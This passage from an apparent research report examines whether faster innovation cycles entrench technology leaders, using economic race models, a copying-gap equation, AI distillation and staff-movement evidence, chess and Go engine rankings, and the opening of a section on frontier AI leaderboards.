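Several researchers have tested these theories by paying people to play simplified patent races. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when tied, that leaders invested more than followers, and that players who started behind were less likely to win. These results are close to what Harris and Vickers predicted, but an earlier test of their model, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave it only limited support. Leaders in that experiment did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened.

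*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races without a finish line in a laboratory experiment. Theory predicted that small changes in the game's parameters would determine whether competition continued or one player became entrenched. The players reacted much less to those changes than predicted, and in most versions of the game the races tended towards an entrenched leader. This is mild evidence for entrenchment, though companies have more time to plan than laboratory players and may follow the theory more closely.

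### What shorter cycles change

Few of these papers vary the length of a product cycle directly, but their results on low interest rates can also be applied to faster iteration. Suppose everyone, including copiers, works four times as fast, and each round costs a quarter as much, so monthly spending stays the same. Suppose also that a given gap between leader and follower still earns the same monthly profit. Counted in rounds, the faster race is then mathematically identical to the original race with a quarter of the interest rate.

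At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar due next round is worth 91 cents today if rounds are yearly and 99 cents if they are monthly. Shorter rounds therefore bring companies closer to the very patient case, in which Cabral and Riordan found that dominance reinforces itself. Liu, Mian and Sufi argue that extremely low interest rates can explain rising market concentration and slower productivity growth. In their model, patience strengthens the leader's incentive to invest more than it strengthens the follower's.

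Other models imply the opposite. In Etro's race without early commitment, a lower interest rate attracts more challengers when entry is free, while the incumbent still spends nothing. Cabral and Riordan's result holds only if companies are patient enough, and a move from 91 to 99 cents might not meet that condition in a given market.

Shorter cycles also reduce the time an innovation has to earn money. If first place brings in $10 million a month and lasts for one round, it earns $120 million with yearly rounds but $30 million with quarterly ones. A round that costs $60 million would then no longer be worth paying for, unless the leader expects to keep first place for several rounds. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a smaller prize favours the leader because followers give up sooner.

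The incumbent's old profits are also less secure, which weakens the replacement effect. In the example of the modest innovation, suppose challengers would take ten years on average to launch the better product. At 10% interest, the incumbent's gain from launching it now is equivalent to $7.5 million a year, slightly less than the challenger's $8 million. If they would take only one year, its gain rises to $10.4 million, and it has the stronger incentive. (This assumes that the new product's profits last. If another product will soon replace it, both gains are smaller.)

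More rounds per year have opposite effects in the two kinds of contest that Deng and colleagues studied. They give the leader in a tug-of-war more chances to build up its advantage, whereas an incumbent with a limited advantage faces more attempts to overturn it. The effect also depends heavily on whether resets, such as a change of method, happen more often when rounds do. If a change of method arrives every five years on average regardless of the number of rounds, a leader has about five rounds between changes when rounds are yearly and sixty when they are monthly.

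In a simplified version of Piazza and Zheng's model, the effect of faster iteration depends heavily on which rates increase. Suppose each company innovates every two years on average when they are one step apart. If the follower innovates first, it takes the lead. If the leader does, it moves two steps ahead, and neither company innovates again until the follower has absorbed enough of the leader's knowledge to be one step behind, which takes ten years on average. The first row of the table uses these rates, and the other rows show what happens when some or all of them quadruple.

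| What speeds up | Leader's average time to innovate | Follower's average time to innovate | Average time for knowledge to spread | Average reign in years | Average reign in leader's cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 2 years | 10 years | 12 | 6 |
| Everything | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3 | 6 |
| Only the leader's research | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years | 42 | 84 |
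| All research, but not the spread of knowledge | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years | 10.5 | 21 |

In the last case, research is four times as fast but reigns are only an eighth shorter in years, because the leader spends most of its reign safely two steps ahead. Real companies would adjust their spending, so the exact figures mean little. But in this model, faster research by everyone does little to shorten reigns unless the leader's knowledge also spreads faster.

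## How copying limits the size of a lead

A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so copying limits how far the leader can pull away. A short equation gives the size at which the gap stops growing.

### The gap equation

Suppose the leader improves by v points a month on some measure of performance, and the follower's own research brings it a points a month. Copying also closes a fraction d of the gap, G, each month. The gap then changes every month by

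v − a − dG

While the gap is small, the follower has little to copy, and a leader with faster research pulls away. As the gap widens, the follower gains more from copying, until it improves as fast as the leader. The gap then stays at (v − a)/d.

For example, suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month, while the follower gains 0.75 from its own research and closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at 5 points, where copying adds 0.5 points a month and both developers improve by 1.25. The follower is then four months behind, because the leader takes four months to gain 5 points. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 5.1 months to catch up rather than four, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

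| What doubles | v | a | d | Gap in points | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| Both developers' research | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| Both developers' research, and copying | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 months | 2.6 months |
| Only the leader's research | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 17.5 | 7 months | 12 months |

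In each of the last three rows, the leader's research runs at double speed, but the lag stays the same, halves or rises to seven months, depending on what else speeds up. In the second row, research speeds up but copying does not, so the same four-month lag covers twice as many of the leader's product cycles.

The lag is (1 − a/v)/d months, so it can never exceed 1/d, which is ten months here. Catch-up time, the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, is ln(v/a)/d and has no upper limit. If the leader's research became a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, the lag would rise only to 9.9 months, but the catch-up time would be more than four years.

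Copying also shrinks sudden gains. If a breakthrough puts the leader an extra 10 points ahead, half of those 10 points are gone after about seven months.

Copying alone never changes who leads, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. But it keeps the follower close enough for luck to put it ahead. If luck moves the gap by about 2 points in a typical month, and whichever developer is behind copies the other, the slower developer in the example would be ahead about 13% of the time. Without copying, it would have less than a 1% chance of being ahead after 100 months. If both developers did twice as many rounds a month but copied no faster, the slower one would be ahead only about 6% of the time, because the gap would double while the effect of luck would grow by less than half.

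### An AI race with copying

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this equation into a model of two countries racing to develop advanced AI, in order to work out how long the leader could safely pause. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months. The follower's speed is

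a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which grows at rate γ as the country adds computing power. The function φ represents the help that AI gives to research, and it rises tenfold over the race. The second term is copying at rate δ, which stops if the follower moves ahead.

The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying. Copying accounts for 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because copying adds less as the gap shrinks. A follower six months behind that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing needs only 4.4 months. That is less than six because computing power has grown since the leader made the same progress.

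These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of any real country. Gan took the six and twelve months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, and chose the rates of copying and research to fit them, so the 81% follows from those assumptions. In a simpler version of the model with the same 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

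The fit also makes the follower very weak at research, working at only 13% of the leader's pace. Progress in Gan's model rises with the square root of computing power, so that pace takes just 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese and open-model developers actually have about a tenth of the leader's computing power, which in the model would let them do research at about 32% of its pace. The model gives a lead of 9.1 months over a slightly weaker follower and 7.6 months over a slightly stronger one, so 12 months is probably too long for such a developer even if the rest of the model is right.

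Growth in computing power also shortens catch-up time even if the gap stays the same. If both countries pause, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Halving the copying rate at the start would lengthen the initial 12 months to 14.9.

### How fast knowledge leaks

Economists have measured how quickly knowledge leaks to rivals in older industries. Using data from 100 American firms, Edwin Mansfield reported in 1985 that rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which used citations, found longer typical delays between firms, of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The delays are probably longer partly because rivals understand an advance well before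 they produce anything that builds on it.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed companies about how they keep the returns from their innovations. In this and later surveys, companies relied more on secrecy and lead time (a head start over rivals) than on patents. A head start protects an innovator better when products go out of date quickly. If rivals need a year to copy a product that stays current for five, the innovator is the only seller for a fifth of that time. If the product stays current for only a year, it is already out of date when the copies arrive.

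At Mansfield's pace, a lab that released a new AI model every three months would have released four more by the time its rivals understood the first. AI methods have often spread faster. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew little more than AlphaFold 2's general design built a similar program. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Labs may copy so quickly partly because a rival's success convinces them that an approach is worth the effort.

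Full publication would speed up copying further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. In that model, the labs also do research more slowly, because none can gain a lead from it. The gap equation leaves out this effect because it treats the leader's research speed as fixed, however much its rivals copy. Real labs release their work with a delay and keep some of it private.

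### Staff moves

People carry methods with them when they change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models, left that summer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he went to OpenAI, and that Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his company's team.

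These moves can widen the gap even as they spread knowledge, if the best people gather at one leading lab. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, according to a venture capital firm's report covered by Fortune (2025). For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. These figures don't measure what the people who moved knew or how much of it their new employers used.

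### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer can therefore collect a rival's outputs quickly enough to keep up with almost any release schedule.

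How much these outputs help depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on worked solutions from three commercial models. On school-level maths problems, its score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On a harder set, the worked solutions brought it to between 12% and 16%, only 1 to 5 points above the 11% it reached with answers alone.

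Sources disagree widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The researcher beren (2026) also thinks people have overstated its effect, and doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs much.

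In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert explains that a rival's outputs mainly help at an early stage of training, when a model learns by imitating examples. The developer still has to produce and filter more data, then run extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. A saving of that size would reduce the disadvantage of the Chinese and open-model developers but not eliminate it.

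Leaders copy too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models, and Epoch AI notes that large labs still follow the academic literature. If the leader in the first example picked up a third of what the follower discovered, its speed would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 points a month, and the lag would grow from four months to five.

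### What slows copying

In the gap equation, the follower starts copying an advance at once. Adding Epoch AI's figure of three months to train a new model would lengthen the lag in the example from four months to seven. Doubling the speed of both research and copying would then cut the lag only to five months, because training would still take three. If the leader keeps its best model private for a while, rivals who rely on its outputs face the same kind of delay.

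Labs can also slow copying by revealing less. In *The Distillation Game*, the smaller model learned less from summaries of another model's reasoning than from the full reasoning, and usually less still from answers alone. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) notes that a developer with access to the best existing solution can refine it, while others have to beat a solution they cannot see. Secrecy may therefore slow the follower's own research as well as its copying. If secrecy halved the copying rate in the example, the lag would double to eight months. If it also cut the follower's own research from 0.75 to 0.5 points a month, the lag would be a year.

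*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that developers with small budgets could catch up much more slowly if leading companies kept their advances in data, algorithms or hardware to themselves. In its model, the smaller developers still catch up eventually, as long as some progress continues to spread.

Followers cannot copy computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the industry cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over roughly two years. But the computing power behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and it explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Some companies used computing power far more efficiently than others, but this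 mattered mostly for smaller models. A follower that learned all of the leader's methods would therefore still trail if it could not afford the hardware.

There may also be a limit to how much a follower can absorb in a month. Small models learn less from a strong teacher than large ones do. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 73% with 32 billion parameters and 29% with 1.5 billion. Suppose the follower in the example could gain at most 0.6 points a month by copying. At the original speeds it needs only 0.5 points a month to keep pace, so the limit makes no difference. If both developers' research speeds double, it needs 1 point a month, and the gap grows by at least 0.4 points every month and never levels off.

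## Chess and Go engine rankings

Chess programs, usually called engines, have competed under the same rules for more than forty years, and volunteers have rated them on a common Elo scale for most of that time. Testers now usually run the engines on equal hardware and can repeat a contest thousands of times. In the 1980s and 1990s, however, the strongest machines relied on special-purpose circuits, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, until ordinary 64-bit processors took away much of that advantage.

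### Year-end leaders since 1984

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played engines against one another at tournament speed and published their ratings until the end of 2023. The table sorts the SSDF's year-end leaders by product name. Each period runs from one year-end to another, so the leader at the end of one period is also the leader at the start of the next.

| Period | Leaders at year-end | Changes of leader | Top rating | Gain per year |
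|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1991 | Novag (1984), Mephisto (1985–1991) | 1 | 1631 to 2127 | 71 |
| 1991–1995 | Mephisto (1991, 1993), Chess Machine (1992), MChess (1995) | 3 | 2127 to 2306 | 45 |
| 1995–2003 | MChess (1995), Rebel (1996), HIARCS (1997), Fritz (1998, 2000, 2002), Chess Tiger (1999, 2001), Shredder (2003) | 8 | 2306 to 2791 | 61 |
| 2003–2005 | Shredder | 0 | 2791 to 2808 | 9 |
| 2005–2012 | Shredder (2005), Rybka (2006–2012) | 1 | 2808 to 3221 | 59 |
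| 2012–2017 | Rybka (2012), Komodo (2013, 2014, 2016, 2017), Stockfish (2015) | 3 | 3221 to 3406 | 37 |
| 2017–2021 | Komodo (2017), Stockfish (2018–2021) | 1 | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |
| 2021–2023 | Stockfish (2021), Leela Chess Zero (2022, 2023) | 1 | 3578 to 3586 | 4 |

First place passed to a different family 18 times out of a possible 38. From 1995 to 2003, every listed leader differed from the one before. Twelve of the changes came by the end of 2003, and only six came in the next twenty years. This slowdown is weak evidence of entrenchment by itself, because gaps also build up between equal rivals whose progress follows a random walk.

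The record has no entry for 1994, and yearly snapshots miss short reigns. In the forum thread *What was the top Chess engine before it was Stockfish* (2018), by Werewolf and others, one member's dated list has Fritz first at the end of 1998, HIARCS and then Chessmaster in early 1999, and Chess Tiger at the end of 1999. Small leads were also uncertain. Stockfish 9's rating in 2018, after 482 games, had a margin of error of more than 30 points either way. When Leela took first place in 2022, its rating was only 3 points higher than Stockfish's first-place rating a year earlier.

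Rybka's seven years at the top may be an exaggeration too. One member of the same thread considered a family of free engines, starting with Ippolit, the strongest from May 2009, while another thought Rybka dominated until February 2011. That month Houdini completed a 23.5 to 16.5 win over Rybka in the final of a new tournament. Rybka was still first on the SSDF list at the end of 2012, so it led for anywhere from three to seven years, depending on which tests one trusts.

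New hardware explains some of the growth in ratings. The top rating jumped 303 points in 2008, when SSDF also moved to a much faster processor. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump as four years of progress at once, in an otherwise regular record from 1984 to 2018. Within three periods when the leaders' hardware stayed the same, the top rating rose by 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, with three changes of leader; by 16 points a year from 2008 to 2016, with three changes; and by 43 points a year from 2017 to 2021, with one. The leader therefore changed less often in each period, while improvement slowed and then sped up. That pattern fits neither the claim that faster iteration entrenches leaders nor the claim that it replaces them more often, although seven changes of leader are too few to rule out much.

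### From three champions to one

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) started in December 2010. Nearly all the strongest engines compete in it, playing long games on powerful computers. Each season's two best engines meet in a final, which now lasts 100 games.

| Season | Dates | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | December 2010 – May 2013 | Houdini |
| 5 | August – December 2013 | Komodo |
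| 6 | February – May 2014 | Stockfish |
| 7 and 8 | September 2014 – November 2015 | Komodo |
| 9 | May – December 2016 | Stockfish |
| 10 | October – December 2017 | Houdini |
| 11 to 14 | January 2018 – February 2019 | Stockfish |
| 15 | March – May 2019 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 16 | July – October 2019 | Stockfish |
| 17 | January – April 2020 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 18 to 29 | May 2020 – April 2026 | Stockfish |

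(TCEC did not complete season 3. It later disqualified Houdini over allegations of plagiarism and annulled the results of its newer versions, including the season 10 title.)

Up to season 18, the title changed hands at ten of sixteen opportunities. Since then Stockfish has defended it eleven times in a row, which is a clear case of entrenchment. If a new champion had remained as likely as before, the chance of eleven straight defences would be about one in 50,000.

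A single final is weak evidence of which engine is stronger, because most games at this level used to be draws. Stockfish and Leela met in three finals between seasons 14 and 17. Leela won 40 games and Stockfish 29, and two equal engines would produce a difference that large nearly a fifth of the time. Luck cannot explain Stockfish's results in the twelve finals since, in which it won 319 games, lost 177 and drew 704. Its score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 41 Elo points over its challengers.

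The 41-point lead is fairly small. Stockfish's developers measured gains of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18 and up to 44 more for version 19, which came out in September 2026, two years after version 17. At that pace, gaining 41 points takes about eleven months, so the engine that wins every season is probably less than a year ahead. This estimate is rough because the finals and the developers' tests use different openings.

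Stockfish's challengers have changed more recently. Leela played in ten of the twelve finals, but a newer engine, Reckless, took its place in season 29. The engines PlentyChess and Torch finished second in TCEC side events in 2026, and Leela came ninth in one of that year's Chess.com events.

### How Fishtest works

Stockfish began as a copy of another engine. In 2008 Marco Costalba took the code of Glaurung, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad, and developed it under a new name. For a while each project borrowed the other's improvements, until Romstad dropped Glaurung in favor of the stronger Stockfish. Costalba originally did the testing alone, which made it a bottleneck, according to lucasart, in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. In 2013 Gary Linscott introduced Fishtest, which spreads the test games over volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes the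 process:

1. A developer changes the code, for example by making the engine spend less time on unpromising moves, and submits the change to the Fishtest server.
2. Volunteers' computers download the current engine, the changed version and a set of chess openings.
3. The two versions play a batch of games in the background, and each computer uploads its results.
4. The server recalculates the statistics as results arrive and stops the test once they are conclusive.

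A change to Stockfish that passes in quick games has to pass again in slower ones, since some ideas only help an engine that is short of time. If it does, the developers can add it to Stockfish, and later changes have to beat the improved version. New neural networks go through the same two stages, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains.

The server uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. For quick games, it compares the possibility that the change gains nothing with the possibility that it gains 2 points. (Slower games use 0.5 and 2.5 points, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*.) After each batch, the server calculates how much more likely the results would be under one possibility than the other. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, it would accept the change at 19 to 1 in favor and reject it at 19 to 1 against. Very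 good and very bad changes therefore need little computing time.

According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the server scores games in pairs, which gives more information than counting wins, draws and losses separately, so fewer games are needed. The server also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

Detecting a small improvement takes many games. A gain of 2 rating points raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.3%. If 60% of games are draws, it takes about 48,000 games for that difference to reach twice the typical error due to luck. A quick game, with 10 seconds per side and an extra tenth of a second per move, lasts about half a minute. One processor core would take more than two weeks to play 48,000 such games, but 10,000 cores could play them in under three minutes. By version 16, Stockfish's developers could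 use tens of thousands of cores.

Stockfish gained 120 rating points in the first 12 months of Fishtest and reached the top of all the major rating lists. By comparison, the top rating on the SSDF list rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020, even with the help of faster hardware. By November 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 20,900 years of processor time and 10.3 billion games to Fishtest, or roughly two million games a day since 2013. Fifty changes worth 2 points each would add up to about 100 points, so a steady advantage too small to notice in one round of changes can eventually decide which engine leads.

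### The neural-network interruption

Conventional engines examine and score millions of positions. For decades, experts wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving points for things such as a well-protected king. In December 2017 Google DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which instead used a large neural network and learned by playing against itself. It reached the level of Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. After nine hours it played Stockfish a hundred times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, but AlphaZero ran on Google's own specialized chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

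DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so volunteers rebuilt it. Linscott, who had developed Fishtest for Stockfish, led the new project, Leela Chess Zero. In its first TCEC season, in April 2018, Leela played 28 games in the lowest division and won only one, when its opponent crashed. DeepMind published more details of AlphaZero that December, and Leela's developers soon used them. Leela then won season 15 in May 2019, 17 months after AlphaZero's match.

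Leela held the title for only about eight months in total, the one real interruption of Stockfish's dominance after 2017. It did not lose a game in season 16, but it missed the final because it drew too often against weaker engines. It regained the title in season 17, then lost it again in July 2020. Stockfish was still using hand-written scoring rules then, and those were improving too. Around the start of 2020, Stockfish's developers rated version 11 as 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten two years earlier.

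A month after winning season 18, Stockfish adopted a neural network of its own. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains the method, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). A chess move usually affects only a few squares, so the engine recalculates only part of the network each time. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, and Stockfish could keep the search code that its developers had refined for years. Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had invented the method, and some of them helped bring it to Stockfish.

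NNUE gained about 93 Elo points in 60,000 quick games and 89 in 40,000 slower ones, while a typical successful change gains a few points at most. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reports that version 12, the first release with NNUE, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. Stockfish's developers expected version 12 to win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. According to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written rules were about 250 points weaker than NNUE by the time the developers deleted them in 2023.

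About a year after version 12, Stockfish's developers noted that several other strong engines had also adopted NNUE. But they also worked with Leela's team on version 14 and trained later networks on Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions. In the gap equation, a leader that borrows from its follower moves further ahead unless the follower gains as much in return.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

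In Go, which was much harder for computers than chess, the old champions stopped winning after a change of method. The UEC Cup, a tournament at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, was held both before and after that change. Crazy Stone won it in 2007, 2008, 2013 and 2015, and Zen in 2011, 2014 and 2016. The other winners were KCC Go (2009), Fuego (2010), Fine Art (2017), Golaxy (2019) and VisionGo (2021). The winner changed from one tournament to the next in ten of eleven cases, a higher turnover than in either chess record.

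Part of this turnover probably comes from the cup's format, which usually ended in a knockout between 16 programs over a single weekend. A program with a 75% chance of beating any rival would win four single-game rounds in a row only 32% of the time. Many of these changes could have happened even if the strongest program had stayed the same, so the cup is much weaker evidence of turnover than SSDF's ratings or TCEC's long matches.

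The cup's winners also played professionals, with extra stones as a handicap. Crazy Stone needed seven stones to beat a professional in 2008, and Zen needed three in 2016. The best programs in the cup therefore improved by about four stones in eight years, though they faced different opponents.

DeepMind's AlphaGo was already much stronger than the other programs. It combined neural networks with the search method they used, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. DeepMind then withdrew AlphaGo from competition. That October it announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and beat the version that had played Ke Jie in 89 games out of 100, equivalent to a lead of about 363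 Elo points.

AlphaGo never entered the UEC Cup, so the strongest program in the world is missing from the cup's list of winners. AlphaGo still affected the results, because DeepMind had published its method and other developers copied it. The Chinese company Tencent began work on Fine Art in early 2016, and the program reached professional strength by the end of the year, about 14 months after AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. In March 2017 Fine Art won the cup and then beat a Japanese professional without a handicap. Zen's developers also switched to deep learning, and their new program, DeepZenGo, came second to Fine Art in the cup and again in a tournament that December. Volunteers built an open-source imitation of AlphaGo, Leela Zero, which later became the starting point for Leela Chess Zero.

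A small team could soon do this too. David Wu released KataGo in February 2019 after a training run that produced 4.2 million games in 19 days, on at most 28 graphics processors provided by his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Much of its efficiency came from learning more from each game. Besides predicting who would win, KataGo's network predicted the final score, the owner of each part of the board and the opponent's next move. Wu also supplied some knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero had to learn by itself. Volunteers later took over the training, much as they do for Stockfish and Leela.

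The evidence on which Go program has led since 2021 is mostly indirect. KataGo seems to be the standard program for analysis. South Korea's national team has trained with it, and two popular Go websites use it to review games. However, this use does not show that KataGo is the strongest program, and private programs such as Fine Art do not have to play it in public.

In 2022 researchers built programs that beat KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too soon, although human amateurs could easily beat those programs. KataGo beats the same amateurs, so a single-number rating such as Elo cannot represent all three results.

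### Why Stockfish stayed ahead

Fast testing was not enough by itself to secure Stockfish's long reign, though it is the most obvious explanation. Stockfish won only two of the six TCEC seasons that followed the launch of Fishtest, while Komodo won three and Houdini one. During those years anyone could read Stockfish's code and see which ideas had passed testing, so rivals could learn from them without repeating millions of test games.

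Rivals can also use the same kind of test, and weaker engines need fewer games because they can test for larger gains. Chessprogramming Wiki suggests testing for gains of 3 points in the top 30 engines and 5 in the top 200, compared with 2 for Stockfish. The number of games needed falls with the square of the gain, so a test for 5 points takes about a sixth as many games as a test for 2. Leela had plenty of computing power. Its volunteers were generating around a million games a day in 2025, though for training rather than testing.

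Stockfish's open code, which let volunteers pool their work, explains more. Other volunteers carried on after Romstad left around 2011 and Costalba in 2014. Houdini, by contrast, had gone more than two years without an update by early 2020. Open code also made it easy for outsiders to bring in NNUE, so Stockfish's developers could benefit from the new method without having to invent it. Fishtest could measure NNUE's value within days.

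Openness also affects the rankings in a less obvious way, because TCEC excludes close copies. Anyone may modify Stockfish and release the result under the same license, so its strongest potential rivals are often versions of Stockfish itself. A hobbyist rating list from February 2026 (SCCT, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Killfish at 3805, each with a margin of error of 5 points. SCCT congratulated the Stockfish team for both engines. If TCEC counted every modified version as a separate competitor, first place might change every season, so the lead belongs more to a shared body of code than to one group of people.

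Engines also have less room to improve than they used to. Regan notes that nearly everyone who studies chess believes perfect play leads to a draw, and engines draw more often as they approach it. Stockfish 14.1 won three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 14 from balanced openings, but gained only about 17 points. SCCT found a difference of just 3 points between versions 17 and 18, while the developers had measured up to 46. The choice of openings probably explains much of this discrepancy, because testers often start from uneven positions to reduce the number of draws.

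If few rating points are left to gain, a follower is less likely to overtake the leader in one step. But the leader should also find it harder to stay clearly ahead, and luck should decide more matches. TCEC has avoided this so far. Draws fell from 78 of 100 games in the season 20 final to 36 in season 29, most likely because the organizers chose sharper openings. Limited room for improvement may explain why challengers rarely make large jumps, but it does not explain why Stockfish in particular keeps winning.

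The commercial engines that once competed for first place have also faded. By version 16, Stockfish's developers described the top of computer chess as firmly in the hands of open-source teams. A company has little reason to spend money on an engine if a stronger one is free. But Stockfish was well ahead before these rivals disappeared. It beat Houdini 59–41 in season 11 and Komodo 60–40 in season 12, and Komodo's successor still reached the final in 2022, where it lost 59.5–40.5. Stockfish's lead was probably more a cause of the commercial engines' decline than a result of it, although the decline may have helped the lead last.

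The best-supported explanation is that fast testing and open development together let Stockfish collect many small gains and adopt the one large change of method, NNUE, before a rival could build a lasting lead. NNUE was unusually easy to adopt because it replaced the scoring rules and left the rest of the engine useful. In Go, much less of the old programs was worth keeping.

### Differences from commercial races

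Stockfish's developers have no product income, so they have no profits to invest in research and no replacement effect to slow them down. The project relies mainly on the time and computing power that volunteers donate, and lucasart hoped that a public ranking of contributors would encourage them to compete. A successful project may attract more volunteers, but this feedback differs from the kind that higher sales create.

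Stockfish stayed ahead for years while publishing everything, which suggests that a leader can keep its position despite heavy copying. A company with the same lead could make copying harder by keeping its methods secret, but it would lose the free help of outsiders. The chess record does not show which effect would be larger, because the leading closed engines had smaller teams and far less testing.

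A lead in chess also doesn't show whether customers would choose the best product. Switching engines costs nothing, and a player analyzing a game would hardly notice a 41-point difference, because Stockfish is far stronger than any human even on old hardware. In business, a company can keep its customers with a slightly worse product if switching is expensive, or lose them to a cheaper product that is slightly worse.

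TCEC also removes an important advantage, better hardware, by running competing engines of the same type on the same machines, however much computing power went into developing them. A company with more money can buy more hardware both to develop its product and to run it for customers. If Stockfish had ten times as many processors as its opponents in every final, its lead would be larger, but the results would no longer measure how good its code was.

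## Frontier AI model leaderboards

AI models have no contest like TCEC, which gives every chess engine the same time limit and settles each game by fixed rules. Testers choose the tasks, decide what counts as a good answer and often let each model use a different amount of computing power, so different rankings can have different leaders. Three of the most widely quoted rankings are the Epoch Capabilities Index, Arena and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

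### How the rankings work

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single capability number for each model from available test results. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch AI compares the difficulty of two tests using the models that took both. A model gets a higher number for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares this method to item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. A model with capability C has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where a is how steeply scores rise with capability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can change the order of past models.

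Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, where a model rated 20 points above another wins about 53% of the votes between them. Because people tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, Arena adjusts for length and style. Its ratings still measure what visitors prefer, which is not always the most accurate answer.

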